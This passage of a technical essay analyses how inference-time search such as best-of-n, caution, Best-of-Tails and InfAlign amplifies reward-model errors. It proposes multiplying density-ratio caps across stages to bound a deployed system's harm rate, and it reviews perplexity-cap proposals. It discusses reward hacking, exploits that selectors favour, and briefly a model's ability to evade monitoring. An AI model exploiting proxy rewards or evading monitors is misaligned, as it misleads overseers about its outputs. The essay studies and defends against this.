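The chi-squared rule limits how far the whole distribution can move, regardless of which kind of unusual answer the selector prefers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026) argue in *From Curiosity to Caution* that this is too conservative because some unusual answers are good. Their method, caution, instead estimates the uncertainty of each candidate.

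Before scoring an answer, a reward model turns it into a long list of internal numbers called features. Yu and colleagues train a small second network to predict those features from the answer, using ordinary samples from the policy. The network should predict well for answers like those it has seen and badly for unfamiliar ones. At deployment, the selector subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each candidate's score and returns the candidate with the highest result. Training the network requires prompts and sampled answers, but no true-reward labels. The method reverses curiosity, a technique that rewards a learning agent for reaching situations it predicts badly.

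They tested caution with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the OASST reward model and up to 512 candidates. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K problems, then also used it on MATH-500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, then the accuracy at 512:

| Selector | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
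|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3%, then 71.5% | 11.5%, then 8.5% | 17.3%, then 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution | 82.6%, then 81.1% | 12.3%, then 10.1% | 18.5%, then 11.0% |
| Familiarity alone | 81.3%, then 80.3% | 13.6%, then 11.9% | 22.9%, then 22.1% |

Caution prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the other two datasets, the best selector chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model. This suggests that the reward model gave little useful information there. Testing how well it ranked answers to the same prompt could have shown this before deployment.

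Some of the benefit may come from format. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000. Caution moved it to 996th, and Yu and colleagues think this was because it lacked the required final line. A short, correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Favoring the right format helps on a benchmark that requires it, but the example does not show that the method can detect a subtle error in a well-formatted answer.

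The predictor must not be too accurate, since a larger network predicted the features better, even for unusual answers, but was worse at selecting answers. The features also have to come from the reward model. Replacing them with the output of a random network, a common choice in curiosity research, cut accuracy at 512 candidates from 81.0% to 74.9% at the same penalty strength. The theoretical support is limited to a simplified linear setting, where caution outperforms best-of-n under fairly strong assumptions.

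### Adapting to each prompt's scores

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) vary the restraint from prompt to prompt according to how the candidates' scores are distributed. They find that exponential weighting, the more optimistic rule, works better for light-tailed distributions and linear weighting for heavy-tailed ones.

Their definition of a heavy tail is unusual. The term normally means that extreme values are common, as in the work of Kwa and colleagues on reward errors. Hsu and colleagues first scale scores to lie between 0 and 1, so no score can be extreme in that sense. They then look at the gap between a score and the maximum of 1, and assume that

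probability that the gap is at most u ≈ u^(1/κ).

A prompt has a heavy tail (large κ) if many answers score close to the maximum, and a light tail (small κ) if such answers are rare. About 40% of answers score within 0.01 of the maximum at κ = 5, compared with 1% at κ = 1 and 0.01% at κ = 0.5.

This definition explains the advice. If many answers already score close to the maximum, choosing the highest can raise the score only slightly, and small scoring errors determine which one is chosen. If high scores are rare, finding one raises the score much more, and a linear rule favours it too weakly. But κ describes only the proxy scores, not whether the rare high ones are correct, so a light tail is not evidence that strong selection is safe.

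For each prompt, Best-of-Tails draws N candidates and estimates κ from the top √N scores. It then computes

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

where κ₀ is typically the median κ across prompts, and gives a candidate with score r the weight [1 + (α − 1) · r/λ]^(1/(α−1)). Near α = 1, this is exponential weighting, as in soft best-of-n. At α = 2, it is linear. The system then samples one candidate according to the weights.

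Hsu and colleagues tested Best-of-Tails on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, with four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. Best-of-n and soft best-of-n typically lost true reward with many candidates, and linear weighting levelled off early. Best-of-Tails reached higher true reward than linear weighting and avoided the decline. The comparison may understate how well InferenceTimePessimism performs, because Hsu and colleagues' linear formula for it omits the threshold that excludes low-scoring answers.

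The tail estimate is noisy with fewer than about 50 candidates, and a distribution with several peaks can distort it. With 64 candidates, it depends on just the top eight or nine scores.

### Which policy the search is anchored to

The four main methods differ in what they ask of a team and what they promise:

| Method | What the team tunes | Data needed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| HedgeTune | The number of draws or the strength of selection | True rewards for a sample of answers | Finds the best setting for that sample if true reward has a single peak |
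| InferenceTimePessimism | β | True rewards to tune β | A limit on the shortfall that more draws do not weaken |
| Caution | The weight of the penalty | Prompts and unlabelled answers from the policy | An advantage over best-of-n in a simplified linear setting |
| Best-of-Tails | λ, κ₀ and the number of top scores used | Candidate scores, plus true rewards for tuning | Approximate bounds for very light and very heavy tails |

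All four methods use the policy that supplies the candidates as their reference point. At their most cautious settings, HedgeTune, InferenceTimePessimism and Best-of-Tails return an ordinary sample from that policy, and the fourth method, caution, returns the candidate that looks most typical of it. The papers often call this policy the reference or base policy, but in a system that adds search after reinforcement learning, it is the trained policy. None of these methods therefore limits how far training has already moved the system from the original reference.

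Suppose 1% of the reference policy's answers contain an exploit. These answers have a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and all other answers have 0 for both. The proxy's root-mean-square error under the reference policy is 0.1. Ideal training on the proxy reward with β = 0.5 raises the share of exploits to about 7% and the error to 0.26. InferenceTimePessimism's guarantee depends on the error under the policy it samples from, so at the same coverage, training makes the guarantee 2.6 times weaker even though the selector is unchanged.

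With its own β also set to 0.5, InferenceTimePessimism returns an exploit 3% of the time when it samples from the reference policy and 20% of the time when it samples from the trained policy. Best-of-64 returns an exploit 47% of the time with the reference policy and 99% with the trained policy. InferenceTimePessimism is much safer in both cases, but it amplifies the exploits that training has made more common.

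Caution can miss an exploit that training has made common, because its predictor learns what is normal from the policy's own samples. Training the predictor on the original reference's answers would avoid this, but it would also penalize any good behaviour the policy had learned in training. For Best-of-Tails, training the policy on the selector's reward pushes scores toward the maximum, which raises κ and should make the method more cautious. But if the team recomputes κ₀ as the median κ for the trained policy, the change largely cancels out. For example, if κ doubles for every prompt, κ₀ doubles too, and α stays the same.

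HedgeTune is less exposed because it uses true rewards for the trained policy's answers. It can detect that further selection is harmful and return a setting of one answer per prompt, but it cannot undo damage already done in training.

There are good reasons to expect training the policy to make a selector less accurate. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model too simple to match human judgement exactly will fit best on the kinds of answers in its training data. As the policy moves away from those answers, the best-fitting reward model changes, and even unlimited data from the original distribution would not correct the mismatch. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes the same loss of accuracy during reinforcement learning and reports that, on a task about complying with or refusing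 requests, policies improved faster when the reward model adapted to the latest policy's answers after each round of training.

None of the experiments with the four methods tested this case. Khalaf and colleagues sampled from a model that had received no reinforcement learning, and the other experiments used publicly released models that had not been trained against the selector used. A team that combines these methods with reinforcement learning should therefore measure the selector's error again on the trained policy's answers. If the error has grown, the team can retrain the selector on those answers, use a selector with different errors, or sample from the original reference model and give up the gains from training.

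## Where to place the limit and how to set it

A team that knows which search its model will use at deployment can plan for it during training instead of restraining the search afterwards. Balashankar and colleagues developed InfAlign for this purpose. Their method improves the answers the search produces, but its KL term still measures the policy before the search, so the limit may not hold for the behaviour users see.

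### Training a policy for a known search

InfAlign aims to find the policy whose answers after search most often beat those of the reference policy with the same search. Balashankar and colleagues prove that ordinary KL-regularized RL can find this policy if the developer first changes the reward. The new reward for an answer is how much the win rate after search rises per small increase in the policy's probability of producing that answer.

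For best-of-4, the new reward at the start of training is −(16/7) · (1 − u⁷), where u is the answer's rank among the reference policy's answers, from 0 to 1. Moving from the 90th percentile to the top raises this reward about 26 times as much as moving from the 50th to the 60th, because a middling answer rarely beats three others. Without search, the two moves raise the reward equally.

The same theory covers worst-of-N, in which an attacker keeps the most harmful of N answers. For worst-of-4, the new reward is −(16/7) · (1 − u)⁷, which depends almost entirely on avoiding the very worst answers.

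The exact reward keeps changing as the policy changes, and computing it means summing over all possible answers. InfAlign's practical version, calibrate-and-transform, uses a fixed approximation:

1. For each training prompt, draw 100 answers from the reference policy, and replace a new answer's raw score with the share of those 100 that it beats.
2. Pass this rank through a fixed curve, such as e^(10u) for best-of-4 or −e^(−10u) for worst-of-4.
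3. Run ordinary RL on the result, with the usual KL penalty.

Ranks without ties are spread evenly for every prompt and reward model, so a team can compare curves in a quick simulation before training anything.

Balashankar and colleagues tested the method on a PaLM 2 model, using as judge a larger reward model whose ratings matched human preferences about 77% of the time. Compared with the best competing method, best-of-4 win rates were up to 3% higher for helpfulness and up to 8% higher for summarization, and worst-of-N win rates were up to 5% higher for harmlessness. The policy trained for best-of-4 also beat the competing methods at N = 2 and N = 32, so a policy trained for one amount of search can still work well with another.

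InfAlign's KL term is meant to preserve the original model's skills, but it doesn't measure how far the whole system moves from that model. If the reward is the answer's rank and β = 0.25, the ideal trained policy is 0.48 nats from the original model, and best-of-4 takes the system to 1.80 nats.

Training the policy for the search can widen this gap. A best-of-4 reward roughly encourages the policy to make the top tenth of answers more common. If the policy uses the same 0.48 nats to do this, the system ends up about 2.1 nats from the reference. The published comparisons plot win rate against the trained policy's KL divergence, so part of InfAlign's advantage may come from extra divergence from the reference that this axis doesn't measure.

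### Penalizing the deployed system instead

The alternative is to choose the policy that maximizes

average reward under π_sys − β · KL(π_sys ‖ π_ref),

where π_sys is the distribution of answers after the search. With best-of-n and no tied scores, some trained policy can produce any desired distribution over ranks. The ideal system is therefore the reference weighted by exp(r/β), whatever the value of n. More search adds no optimization, because training compensates for it.

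This compensation can make the policy itself much worse than the reference. Suppose the ideal system behaves like best-of-4 on the reference policy, but the team deploys it with 64 draws. Training then has to make the policy so poor that its best answer out of 64 is only as good as the reference's best out of four. A single answer from that policy would rank, on average, at the 6th percentile of the reference's answers, and users would get answers that poor if someone later turned the search off. A penalty on the system therefore works best alongside the ordinary penalty on the policy, with n small enough that training can still improve the policy.

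The computation needed to estimate the system's divergence depends on the search method. Best-of-n mainly requires averaging log(π / π_ref) over the winning answers. RL algorithms such as GRPO already draw a group of answers for each prompt. With a group of 16, a team can estimate the best-of-4 average from all 1,820 ways of choosing four answers, and the top answer wins in a quarter of those. This takes no extra sampling, but the estimate is noisier because it depends mostly on a few high-scoring answers. For best-of-64, the group needs at least 64 answers.

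Tree search takes far more compute. At 50 simulations per token, one 500-token training answer takes 25,000 simulations. If an agent reads error messages between attempts, the probability of its final answer has no simple formula, because it is a sum over every sequence of failures that could have come before.

*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026) extends InfAlign's objective to several searches and several rewards at once, but it too computes the KL divergence for the trained policy. In its simplest example, an answer is a number between 0 and 1, and one reward is highest at 0 and the other at 1. Training on the average of the two rewards gives a policy that always answers 0.5 and scores 0.75 on each. Training for best-of-2 gives a policy that spreads its answers evenly over the range. A user who picks the better of two answers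 by the reward they care about then scores 0.83 on average, but a user who takes a single answer scores only 0.67.

Takakura and colleagues' algorithm could be a step toward a penalty on the whole system. At each update, it uses the sampled group to estimate how a small change in the policy would change the reward after the search. The system's KL divergence also depends on the policy, so the same kind of estimate could in principle cover it. They use the estimate only for the reward, though, and their proof that training converges would need to be extended. Liu and colleagues' tree search comes closer to a penalty on the whole system, but it penalizes only the part of the departure that comes from training, and only at deployment.

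### A procedure for setting the limit

Until training methods handle the whole system, a team has to do the accounting itself. The following procedure uses the rules for combining stages and needs no special training method:

1. Name the reference policy and the harm. For an agent, the reference should be the original model run once with the same tools, since a model without tools cannot delete a database. Estimate how often the reference causes the harm, and decide how often the deployed system may cause it. The second rate divided by the first is the allowance.
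2. Choose a unit that suits the harm. A density ratio suits rare, severe harms. A gradual loss of quality is easier to track by plotting true reward against the amount of search. Actions with lasting effects also need a running total across all attempts, including failed ones.
3. List every stage that selects. Besides RL and the main search, the list may include repeated rounds of training, filters, retries, a choice among several versions of a prompt, and users who press "regenerate" until they like the answer. If the company trains its next model on the answers that the search selected, that is another stage.
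4. Combine the stages. Density-ratio caps multiply, while KL divergence has to be measured on the answers that the system returns.
5. Compare the result with the allowance. If it is too high, cut the stage that contributes least to quality for its factor.
6. Test the assembled system at the largest search it permits, and at several smaller settings.
7. Repeat the calculation and the test whenever n, the selector or the model changes.

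The smaller settings in step 6 matter because harm does not always grow with n, so a team that tests only the largest search could miss a worse result at a smaller one. If harmful answers sit at about the 95th percentile of the selector's ranking, best-of-20 makes them about 7.5 times as common, while best-of-64 makes them only 2.5 times as common because it usually finds a higher-scoring answer.

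The list should also include decoding settings. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 90% of the probability. This raises the probability of each remaining token by up to 11%, and the increases multiply over a long answer. The team should therefore measure the trained policy's departure with the settings it will use in deployment.

### A worked case

Suppose the reference policy produces a certain harmful output once in ten million answers, and the team will tolerate it once in ten thousand. The output can then become up to 1,000 times as likely as under the reference policy. Training makes no output more than ten times as likely, which leaves a factor of 100 for everything after training.

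| System | Calculation | Largest possible factor | Highest possible harm rate | Within the allowance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample from the trained policy | 10 | 10 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Best-of-64 | 10 × 64 | 640 | about 1 in 15,600 | Yes |
| Best of 4 outputs, each a best-of-64 | 10 × 64 × 4 | 2,560 | about 1 in 3,900 | No |
| Best-of-4 at each of 5 steps | 10 × 4⁵ | 10,240 | about 1 in 980 | No |

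The third system may be the second one with a regenerate button. The developer stayed within the allowance by choosing 64 draws, but users who compare four responses take the system past it. If the developer expects this, it can use best-of-25 instead, which makes the factor exactly 1,000 when a user chooses among four responses.

In the last system, choosing between two candidates at each of the five steps would reduce the factor to 320, while choosing among three would give 2,430. A team that wants stronger selection at each step has to use fewer steps or tighten the limit on training.

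The calculation assumes a training cap of 10, which most trained models don't have. A 0.1-quantilizer has a cap of exactly 10. If rewards are between 0 and 1 and β is at least 0.43, the ideal solution of the KL-penalized objective also stays under 10, but real training may not reach that solution.

A team that has both the trained policy and the reference model can also impose a cap at deployment. The system draws an answer from the trained policy and computes the ratio of the answer's probabilities under the two models, π/π_ref. If the ratio is at most 5, the system accepts the answer. If the ratio is higher, the system accepts the answer with probability 5 divided by the ratio, and otherwise draws again. The distribution of accepted answers then has a density ratio to the reference model of at most 5/A, where A is the share of drawn answers that the system accepts.

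In the earlier example with normally distributed scores and β = 0.5, the system would accept about 60% of answers, and no answer would be more than 8.3 times as likely as under the reference. This works for short outputs and modest training. If a model had moved 20 nats from its reference, the system would reject almost all its answers, and A would be so small that the cap would be meaningless.

The harm rate under the reference is the other weak point. If no harm appears in N independent trials, the true rate is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. Confirming a rate of one in ten million would take about 30 million answers with no harm, so teams will usually have to estimate it indirectly. Any error in that estimate changes the calculated harm rate by the same factor. If the real rate is one in a million, the best-of-64 system could cause harm once in about 1,600 answers, six times the tolerated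 rate.

### Why the limit belongs on the system

Users receive what the system returns, so a limit on anything else protects them only indirectly. When different teams handle different stages, each can meet its own target while their combined effect exceeds the limit for the whole system. If three teams each allow a factor of 20, the total is a factor of 8,000 because the factors multiply, and none of them will find the problem by checking its own stage.

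The search is also easy to change after release. The developer fixes β when it trains the model, and lowering the resulting departure means training again or adding a correction at deployment. But an engineer can raise n from 4 to 64 by editing a number in a configuration file, and falling prices make this more tempting. In the worked case, the change would use up a factor of 16 without changing the model or any figure in its training report.

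InfAlign gives another reason not to measure the policy alone. A policy trained for use with search may look unremarkable when sampled once, because training concentrated on answers that the selector will find later. As developers train more models this way, measuring only the policy will give less information about the deployed system.

### Objections and replies

A limit on the whole system needs one scale for all the stages. KL divergence does not provide it, because a nat of RL and a nat of selection can change the reward by very different amounts. Density ratios are easy to combine across stages, but an ordinary KL-trained policy has no known cap on its ratio, so the total could look precise while relying on a guess for the training stage.

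A team can avoid part of this problem by sampling the trained policy, counting how often the harm occurs, and using that measured rate in place of the first row. If the rate is p, best-of-64 can raise it to at most 64p, regardless of the training or the reference policy. The reference policy is still useful for harms that nobody has listed, because a density-ratio cap covers those too.

A harder objection is that a limit set by multiplying worst cases together can be far too strict. The factor of 64 applies only if the selector ranks every harmful answer above all the others. If harm is unrelated to the score, best-of-64 leaves the rate of harmful answers unchanged, and if the selector ranks harmful answers in the bottom half, selection almost eliminates them. A developer that always assumes the worst may give up useful search, or come to ignore a limit that its systems break every day without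 visible harm.

The actual factor is easy to estimate from the selector's ranking. For rare harms and n independent draws, it is the average of n · u^(n−1) over harmful answers, where u is the share of the policy's ordinary answers that score below the harmful one. With 64 draws, the factor is 0.08 for harmful answers at the 90th percentile and 34 for those at the 99th. A team can therefore collect harmful answers from adversarial testing, use the selector to rank them against ordinary answers to the same prompts, and compute the average without waiting for rare harms to occur.

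The accuracy of this estimate depends on the examples. If testers write clumsy harmful answers and the model's own are more polished, the selector will rank the model's higher than the testers'. The estimate also doesn't apply to users who select with their own criteria, so the factor of n is still the right one for them.

Some would object to limiting search when the selector is reliable. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) define a reward model's accuracy as the share of output pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward, and note that lower accuracy makes reward hacking more likely. If the selector ranks every pair correctly, it picks the best of n candidates, so extra draws never lower the expected true reward and a limit on n can only lower quality.

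The argument holds for perfect accuracy, but a nearly perfect selector can still fail badly. Suppose one answer in 200 contains a serious flaw, and the selector ranks those answers first when it should rank them last. It orders all other pairs correctly, so its accuracy is 99%. Best-of-64 returns a flawed answer 27% of the time, and best-of-1,000 returns one 99% of the time. Accuracy is an average over all pairs, so it can be high even when the selector misranks the few answers at the top, which determine what search returns. Razin and colleagues also warn that accuracy on a standard benchmark may be misleading when the policy's own outputs differ from those in the benchmark.

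Even a perfectly accurate selector checks only the goal it scores, just as a proof checker checks only the written specification. For example, a selector that picks the fastest of many programs may pick one that leaves out the security checks.

A second result from the same paper is relevant to how to divide optimization between training and search. Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model can rank every answer correctly and still train a policy poorly. If it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to produce, the reward has little variance, and RL improves the policy extremely slowly. Their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters agreed with the theory, and in some cases a less accurate reward model trained the policy better than the true reward did.

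Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, so small differences between them don't slow it down. A team whose reward model ranks answers accurately but gives them similar scores may therefore do better to train lightly and select more. This would keep more of the original model's behaviour, and the team could turn the selection off later. The plan would be a poor one if the selector made serious mistakes among the answers it ranks highest.

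Teams can settle many of these disputes by direct measurement when the harm is common enough to observe. To show that a system causes harm less than once in ten thousand answers, a team needs about 30,000 independent runs without any harm. For best-of-64, that means generating 1.92 million answers, but people or trusted classifiers have to check only the 30,000 that the system returns.

The team could instead test the trained policy and rely on the cap of 64. It would have to show that fewer than one in 640,000 single answers is harmful, which means checking 1.92 million answers and finding none harmful. The labeling is much more expensive, but this test covers every possible selector, including an attacker's, while testing the assembled system covers only the selector used in the test. A developer that controls the selector can use the cheaper test of the assembled system, and one that doesn't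 should pay for the test of the trained policy if it can.

The case for a limit on the system is stronger where the harm is severe and the developer controls the search. The limit on the trained policy is still necessary, because the product of the factors can't be smaller than its first term, the trained policy's contribution, and because some users will take the model out of the system meant to contain it.

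### Who controls the search

A company that runs its own product can set n, choose the selector and log every attempt. If it offers the model through an application programming interface (API), it loses some of this control. It still runs the reasoning and any search built into the service, and it can limit how many answers a customer requests. But the customer can send the same question many times, reword it slightly, or spread requests over several accounts, and then select among the answers on their own computer.

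The developer has to include these outside choices in its calculation. One way is to set a budget per customer and topic instead of per request. If the tolerated rate for a harm is one in ten thousand and a customer may draw 100 answers on a sensitive topic, the model's individual answers must be harmful at most once in a million. The budget is hard to enforce against someone who uses many accounts, so the figure should include a margin.

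A developer who releases a model's weights cannot limit the search. Anyone who downloads the model can draw a million answers, use any selector, and undo the safety training by training the model further. If an attacker can draw 10,000 answers and the developer tolerates a one-in-ten-thousand chance that the attack succeeds, at most one answer in 100 million can be harmful. Showing this by sampling would take about 300 million answers with no harmful ones among them. For severe harms, the developer therefore needs evidence that the model lacks the relevant ability, not just that it seldom uses it.

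Publishing both the reference model and the trained model makes measurement easier, because any company that builds on them can then compute log(π / π_ref) for the answers its system returns. A customer of an API that hides these probabilities can't do this, even if it wants to stay within a limit. Providers could help by reporting how far each model is from its reference and how much search their safety tests covered.

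### Tests that include search, and proposals that leave it out

Some safety tests already allow for repeated attempts. The UK's AI Security Institute has models carry out long attacks on simulated networks called cyber ranges. According to the Substack article *How good is Mythos?*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step range. The article counts the range as finished if the model completes every step in at least one of ten attempts.

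Scoring the best of ten attempts measures the system, and it is a fair measure for this threat because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Ten attempts are still few, since a model that succeeds on 5% of attempts would fail all ten about 60% of the time, while an attacker who could make 100 attempts would have a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. A report on such a test is more useful if it gives the success rate per attempt, the number of attempts and the computing budget for each.

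Most proposals to limit AI development have been about the model. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the passage in which developers would agree on common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached an agreed milestone.

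A perplexity limit restricts how capable the underlying model is, while a conservatism budget restricts how far behaviour may move from a reference. Both require choosing the stage at which to measure. Perplexity is measured after pretraining, before RL or any search, so it is the same whether the model answers at once, reasons for an hour or chooses among a thousand attempts.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's own figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but noted that it does not depend on RL at all. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives examples in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss (the logarithm of perplexity), but on Anthropic's measure of overall capability GPT-4o scores 127 and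 o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Both o1 and o3 learned through RL to reason at length before answering, so their higher scores combine the effects of training and extra computation at deployment. The figures don't show how much each contributed. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) similarly concludes from OpenAI's graph that pretraining barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the progress in that period came from later training and the move to reasoning models.

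Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates how much progress a cap would leave, using 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equally good pretraining, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at fixed perplexity was about 52% as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%.

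If the result carries over to the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, particularly if a cap left later training and deployment-time computation as the only ways to improve models. Companies would then invest more in both, so progress might be faster than the trend from a period without a cap suggests.

This shift would also affect safety. 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's concern that limiting only pretraining would push companies toward more RL, which he considers more likely to produce unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of RL training environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. In the worked case, a cap on pretraining alone would limit the reference model's ability while encouraging larger factors at every later stage.

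Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, note that Pachocki listed advances outside pretraining among the proposal's difficulties. They think it is plausible that later training alone could turn existing pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support the cap as a first standard that could be extended to other kinds of progress, but say that a lasting slowdown would need more than a limit on perplexity.

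On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. That comparison has to use the deployed system, since people will face the model with its tools, reasoning time and many attempts. According to 凤凰网, Kaplan also suggests looking beyond pretraining and tracking a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

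These measures would reflect the effects of RL, but they would reflect the effects of search only if the tests use it. A capability score from one attempt at medium reasoning effort is weak evidence of what a product can do with a hundred attempts at maximum effort. Any shared limit would have to specify the amount of search in the test and require a new test before a company offers more search.
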